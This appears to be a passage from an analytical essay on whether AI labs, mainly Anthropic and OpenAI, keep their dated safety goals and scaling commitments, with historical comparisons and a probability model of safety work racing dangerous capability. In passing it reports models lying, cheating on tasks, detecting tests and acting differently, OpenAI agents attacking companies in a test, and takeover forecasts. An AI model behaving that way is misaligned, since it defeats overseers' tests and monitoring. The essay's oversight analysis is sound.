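| Choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Two begun, announced 2 April | None |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | High | Met on 29 March | None, but no further goal followed |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need | 2 April | 15 May | None given | "Broadly achieved" by 30 September | Deadline moved to 30 September |
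| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | None given | Met | "Provable inference" became "inference verification" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | None given | Counted as met on 8 July | None |
| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, retired 19 October | Loosened in July |
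| Automate the search for ways around safeguards | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Met on 6 October | None |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals by their original deadlines, if we count two that it announced as complete a day and a week after they were due. That is a better rate than governments achieved with most of their biodiversity targets, but Anthropic chose its own goals and most were modest. It could meet one by starting some projects and two others by writing something. Only the goal on getting around safeguards required the company to beat an opponent.

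Anthropic pays a group of outsiders to find ways of tricking its models into helping with dangerous weapons. It wanted an automated system that could find at least as much as all of them together. It compared the system with the outsiders on eight questions and three generations of the filters that block help with biological weapons. In all 24 combinations the system did at least as well as the best human entry, and in 23 it did better. The system took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the people.

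Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the goal but finished almost three months early. The result shows that the company has become better at finding holes in its safeguards, but it doesn't show that there are fewer holes. The comparison also left out chemical weapons, which the goal covered. And Anthropic hopes to use the method to stay ahead of government-backed teams, which would be tougher opponents than people competing for rewards.

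The delayed goal was part of a project to test how Anthropic's research would work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the outside world. Ten days before the May deadline, the company postponed the goal to September to put the resources into more general security improvements. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". That doubt matters more than the delay, because the protection may not be ready when Anthropic needs it. By October the company sounded more hopeful. It had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on physical security.

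### The alignment goal that Anthropic retired

Claude's constitution is a public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. By 1 October the company aimed to check a sample of its training data against the constitution and to use interpretability when testing new models. It also planned to test its arguments that its models are aligned, probably by seeing whether its methods could catch models it had trained to misbehave.

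On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had done this last part "not as extensively as we had intended". It had checked the training data at first but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

Stopping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, but Anthropic designed this one to look for blatant conflicts that Claude itself could detect. Finding none is therefore weak evidence about subtler conflicts.

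Anthropic had also loosened part of the goal in July, in what it called a clarification. It had originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. If it changed the internal version on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the old wording would require it to publish the change by 1 April, and the new wording by 30 July.

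Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of its model testing that did not involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It managed to use interpretability but fell short on testing its own arguments, where it had been more confident. It had warned that such testing would take more work than it had done by then. Seven goals are too few to judge its calibration, and "moderate" could mean anything from 40% to 75%.

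Anthropic's roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Five other goals are still open. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and to closely monitor all important AI development inside the company. It also plans to publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026 and one on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. It can also meet the goal on pace by explaining why it decided against making a proposal.

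The fifth open goal is a broad improvement in security by July 2027. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, the company would have such systems several months before its security improvements were due. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, and hopes and expects to meet its targets on time or early. This is the closest the roadmap comes to a judgment that the work is on track.

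### Who checks the grades?

Anthropic sets these goals, decides whether it has met them and chooses what to leave out of the public version of its roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as the company "grading its own homework". The one internal safeguard is that all full-time employees can read the full roadmap and could object to a false claim.

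Outside reviewers have had limited access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models. Its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect better terms in future because Anthropic has promised outside evaluators much deeper access.

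Another problem, which better checking would not solve, is that most of the goals, like the biodiversity targets that governments met, are for effort rather than results. That is why the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July did not count against any of the goals.

### The commitment to pause

The roadmap was part of a much larger change. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required safeguards to match each level of dangerous ability in a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was more explicit about pausing. If the company's AI advanced faster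 than its safety procedures, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

The policy required Anthropic to have the safeguards ready by the time a model became dangerous, however soon that happened, rather than by a fixed date. This is a good design for a field where nobody knows how fast the danger will grow, but it depends on someone recognising when a model has become dangerous.

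Anthropic kept the main part of the commitment while the old policy was in force. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, against theft of its models and their use for chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that its models were dangerous enough to require these protections.

Anthropic also relaxed some of its requirements. A review described by Anthropic (2026) found that in 2024 the company had finished one set of safety tests three days late. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month the ASL-3 protections took effect, it decided that they did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a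 model. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. But an outsider who checked only whether the company had met its current standard would have missed all three changes.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The levels of danger were much harder to recognise than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Governments had done little, and the company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

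Its main argument was that if one lab paused while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises to delay if the company has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this omits the most likely situation, in which a close competitor has weaker safety measures. When Anthropic leads, it promises to require a "strong argument" that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but Mowshowitz objects that the company would presumably judge its own argument.

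Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She thought it had always paid too little attention to the harm that AI already does.

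Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. The commitment was therefore weaker than most people believed, and the company had not corrected them. Retaining the commitment might also have tempted Anthropic to deny that its models had reached a dangerous level, since admitting this could have forced a pause. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its commitment than to retain one it would not follow.

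That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it is also a reason to discount such promises. Anthropic met the easier requirements and rewrote the policy before it reached the harder ones. People who had relied on the promise, for example in deciding whether to work there, learned how limited it was only after Anthropic had dropped it.

On the other hand, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, although its policy did not clearly require the delay. A company can be more or less cautious than its commitments, so a policy's text is an imperfect guide to what the company will do.

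Anthropic has also continued to revise its definition of AI that can automate research, the threshold for its most demanding plans. Under the July update of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI that makes research dramatically faster does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and admits that it has been hard to define. But because Anthropic can redefine the threshold, it can also postpone what it must do when a model crosses it.

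### Promises to governments

In July 2023, the month OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of them without a deadline. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on their abilities and limits. Nine more companies joined later.

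In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. That low average could partly reflect secrecy, since a company may have good security that it does not disclose. OpenAI's high score also depends heavily on which promises were counted, and these did not include its pledge of computing power.

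At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks, so at least four of the original 16 still had none a year after the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

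The Seoul signers, including Anthropic, also agreed to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with that promise. But each company may choose its own limits, so Anthropic could comply by setting them high enough. An assessor who counted published frameworks would have recorded Anthropic as compliant both before and after it dropped its commitment to pause.

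### OpenAI's date for a research assistant

OpenAI has also set dates for what its AI should be able to do. In October 2025 Altman announced a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, and added that the company might completely fail to meet it. The announcement included no test of success.

OpenAI's figures from mid-August 2026 show that people still had to help with more than half of the longer tasks its agents completed. OpenAI could reasonably say that it had what Altman promised, since human interns need help too, but a critic could reasonably reply that an assistant that needs so much help is not yet automated.

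Either way, OpenAI got much closer to this goal than to the one it set in 2023. That earlier goal, Superalignment, required both an AI system that could do research and evidence that people could trust it with alignment. OpenAI now has agents that can do hours of research with some help, but Pachocki warns that the company's main method of checking what they intend is becoming less reliable.

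## How far does the record apply to AI safety?

The table counts official verdicts on non-AI goals whose deadlines have passed. It leaves out ratings of single countries and agencies, and goals whose results are not yet settled.

| Field | On-track verdicts that were right | Off-track verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Development goals for the world | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Polio | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
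| HIV treatment | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Biodiversity, 2014 ratings | 2 of 4 | 46 of 47 |
| Climate targets | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| US year 2000 repairs and chemical weapons | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 54 of 56 |

On-track verdicts were right 64% of the time and off-track verdicts 96%. We can't infer from either figure how often AI safety goals will be met, because the cases aren't a random sample. Governments and agencies met 11 of the 70 goals, or 16%, but without the biodiversity targets they met eight of 19, or 42%. A base rate for AI drawn from this record would therefore depend heavily on which goals were counted.

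The table is a better guide to which verdicts go wrong. Most of the correct on-track verdicts were about goals that officials had almost reached or could reach at their existing pace. The two polio verdicts and the one on HIV treatment in 2020 were wrong, and all three were about goals that required faster progress than before. A claim that alignment will be ready in time would resemble those three, since researchers don't yet know how to align AI that is far more capable than people.

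### Where the comparison holds

Labs judge their own progress, as ministries do, and in one case outsiders can compare a lab's public and private estimates. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the confidential version, where it gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and considered a figure above two plausible. The evaluator METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators.

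The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But few readers would have guessed that this estimate was almost exactly two. Readers of Britain's climate plan also couldn't see officials' private doubts about it.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR also thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

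Competition is probably a bigger problem in AI than in the older cases. Railway promoters competed for money, which rewarded optimistic forecasts, but health agencies did not compete in ways that made polio harder to control. AI labs compete to build the systems that their safety work is supposed to control. Amodei recommends that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, but Anthropic is starting with 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes this gap as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models.

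Alignment may have a hard final stretch, as polio eradication does. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak wrote that people could still trick models into misbehaving, and that models still lied, cheated on tasks and were far from reliable enough for high-stakes work. If a lab's agents carried out ten million tasks a day and did something seriously wrong in one out of every 10,000, there would be 1,000 serious failures a day. Preventing 99% of them would still leave ten a day, probably the ones hardest to find in tests.

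Labs, like governments, often report effort instead of results. Most of the dated goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap were for effort. Amodei said delaying the next model had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is useful work, but the number doesn't show how many issues remain or whether the worst ones were fixed.

### Where it breaks down

Nearly 200 governments shared the biodiversity targets, whereas only a few companies build the most capable AI models. AI is closer to the case of the ozone treaty, which succeeded partly because only a few dozen companies made CFCs. But CFC makers could sell substitutes, and AI labs have no safer product that customers would accept in place of a more capable model. Amodei also writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", some of them in China. His plan therefore includes cooperation with China on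 safety, and the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China to report incidents.

Labs also have some control over when the danger arrives, because they can hold back a model. WHO couldn't delay polio in this way. Anthropic has delayed training its next model, put off the full use of one frontier model inside the company, and recently paused the general release of new ones. Postponing a dangerous model may be a success if the lab uses the time well, whereas moving a deadline for polio or the Chesapeake Bay usually meant that officials had failed.

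However, postponing a release removes only the dangers that come from release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked other companies during a test. Control over the date also helps only if the people who decide hear the warnings and act on them. NASA, for example, could have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger but did not.

The most important difference may be that AI can help with safety research. Vaccinators never had a tool that improved as fast as the problem grew. Barak thinks that people can already no longer reliably supervise models, but that alignment has kept improving because labs can use models to monitor other models.

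But he expects AI to assist researchers without being a "magic bullet". In his view, alignment requires researchers to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and control of groups of agents. He thinks this will take many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea that an AI system might supply.

### What is harder about AI

The deadlines for polio and chemical weapons moved later, but the date by which alignment must be ready can move earlier without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose researchers have 30 problems to solve in three years and solve ten in the first year. Meanwhile, AI improves faster than expected, and dangerous systems are now due a year earlier. The researchers then have one year to solve the remaining 20 problems, so they must work twice as fast even though they were on schedule.

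Even that example assumes that someone can count the problems. Alignment has no agreed figure for the current level, the target level or the years left, so nobody can calculate the required rate of progress.

OpenAI has suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This might show how fast models are improving, but it can't show whether they are safe. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on technology and education, thinks OpenAI's proposal amounts to no limits.

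Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to a PulseAugur summary, METR raised this concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Barak warned that if models began to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment, because models already have a lot of information about their own situation.

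The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, which until 2015 sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during ordinary drives. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models during real work. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately and could explain it afterwards, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests, and perhaps monitoring too, without its developers knowing.

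### An invented race

To see how much these differences matter, suppose a lab plans to finish its safety work in three years and expects dangerous AI in four. Both figures are medians, so each event is as likely to happen before its date as after it.

Suppose also that both times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.4. In this distribution errors multiply, so taking twice as long as expected is as likely as taking half as long. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the safety work takes between 2.0 and 4.5 years, and the same chance that dangerous AI arrives in 2.7 to 6.0 years. If the two times are independent,

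chance that safety comes first = Φ(ln(C ÷ S) ÷ √(0.4² + 0.4²))

where S is the median time for safety, C is the median time for dangerous capability, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For three and four years, this is Φ(0.288 ÷ 0.566) = Φ(0.51), or about 69%. A plan with a whole year to spare would still fail about three times in ten.

| Situation | Safety ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Chance that safety comes first |
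|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 3 years | 4 years | 69% |
| Safety takes 60% longer | 4.8 years | 4 years | 37% |
| The same, but dangerous AI comes two years later | 4.8 years | 6 years | 65% |

An overrun of 60% isn't extreme, since the Canadian students took 64% longer than they expected to finish their theses. If the overrun were instead 17%, the average delay that consultants found in large British building projects, the chance would be 59%.

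If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of work, the chances stay at 69% as planned and 37% with the overrun, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two times. But the planned gap shrinks from one year to six months, which leaves less time to notice a mistake and correct it.

The chances change a lot if AI speeds up capabilities and safety research by different amounts. In the case with the 60% overrun, if AI doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the chance that safety comes first falls from 37% to 20%. If the two speed-ups are swapped, it rises to 57%.

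Safety work could speed up less than AI development because some of its steps take a fixed time. Suppose one of the three planned years is spent watching how models behave in real use, which AI can't shorten. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, safety and dangerous AI both take two years, and the chance that safety is ready in time falls from 69% to 50%. But a lab can use more of its AI for safety, and Anthropic's automated search for holes in its safeguards shows how much time that can save.

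A slowdown also helps more when AI is speeding up research. In the overrun case with both speeds doubled, two extra years raise the chance from 37% to 82%, compared with 65% without the doubling. This assumes safety researchers can keep using the AI that makes them faster. They would gain less if they also lost access to better models during the slowdown.

The assumption that the two times are independent matters less. They may rise and fall together, for example because one unexpected obstacle slows all AI research. A positive correlation makes the more likely outcome even more likely. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance under the original plan from 69% to 76% and lowers the chance with the overrun from 37% to 32%.

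### When might AI automate AI research?

The real dates are much less certain than the invented ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. All six forecasters, who work on the AI Futures Project, now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their separate methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

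*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. It adds that many people remain sceptical. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

The AI Futures forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI able to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change and somewhat more confidence. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave AI only an even chance of replacing human AI researchers before 2029. Less than three months later, the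 group moved its forecast to 2027.

Forecasts of AI progress have also been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked an earlier scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. On the measures they could quantify, progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. But by November 2026, they estimated that AI was speeding up its own development five months ahead of the scenario.

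### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low,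 which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to such tests than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. But most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks.

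Research may also speed up less than coding does, because other work can hold programmers back. Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, modelled this effect. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and half choosing ideas and interpreting results. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects, because the other work would take as long as before.

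METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can't check this well because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has also said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in his lab's recent progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

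AI is probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but it is unclear by how much. The amount matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, which the company crosses when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

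### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei wants the law to require labs to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. METR's work at Anthropic shows how such access might work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

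The arrangement gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were not just confirming what they already believed. They also had better terms than METR had for its October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic had the right to block. This time Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence.

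Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders must then take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the full report. The polio campaign's monitoring board had more freedom than METR, since it did not show the campaign its drafts.

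Time may be a bigger obstacle. Fiscal councils took up to five years to improve governments' forecasts. If AI begins to replace human AI researchers in 2027, evaluators who arrived in 2026 may have too little time to change how labs judge themselves. They can still make their own judgments, as METR did. But METR's main study measured how fast capabilities were improving, so it is much weaker evidence of how long the safety work will take.

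### Tests before each step

Under OpenAI's proposal, a lab would have to prove that its safeguards work before moving to each new level of capability. Such a rule works best when outsiders can easily tell whether someone has broken it, as they could with the chimney monitors in the acid rain programme.

Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is much harder to apply. With estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a lab and an outside evaluator could honestly disagree about whether the lab had passed the threshold of two. A rule could require the lab to act unless it can show that it is below the limit. Given METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic could not have shown this and would have had to act. Such a rule would sometimes cause unnecessary delays. Someone other than the lab would also need to set the limit, since Anthropic has revised its own thresholds several times.

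Passing a test doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. Amodei therefore wants labs to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with safety laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That would give labs a reason to look for problems the official tests miss.

### Published confidence levels

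The AI Futures forecasters show why it would help if more institutions published probabilities. In August even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They now estimate from METR's figures that it is. If that estimate is right, the forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. One bad score doesn't show that forecasters are poorly calibrated, but this one led them to look for the fault in their model and publish what they found.

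Anthropic's August report would also have been more informative if it had given the chance that the true figure was above two. Readers would have learned how close the company thought it was, without seeing any secret data.

Most published probabilities, though, have been about capabilities. The AI Futures forecasters say that companies are "not on track" to align an AI system able to replace human researchers, but their summary gives no probability for that. A useful safety forecast would name a test and a date. Labs could also publish the range of their staff's forecasts, which would make it harder for managers to hide disagreements like the one at NASA before the Challenger accident.

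### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives safety staff time to study a new model before it helps build a more capable one. The wait resembles the nine-month margin American agencies had for their year 2000 repairs.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei calls the wait a small first step and may lengthen it. He says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

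Häggström assumes that Claude would reach a critical level of capability six generations after self-improvement takes off. The invented race can illustrate how much waits of different lengths would help over six generations, starting from the case where safety work takes 60% longer than planned and has a 37% chance of finishing first.

| Wait after each of six models | Total delay | Chance that safety comes first |
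|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37% |
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 41% |
| 60 days | About a year | 53% |
| 90 days | About a year and a half | 59% |

These figures are upper limits, because a lab can keep using its previous model for research during the wait. They also apply only if every competitor waits. If one close rival doesn't, dangerous AI could arrive almost as soon as it would without a wait, and a lab that waits alone would mainly change who builds it.
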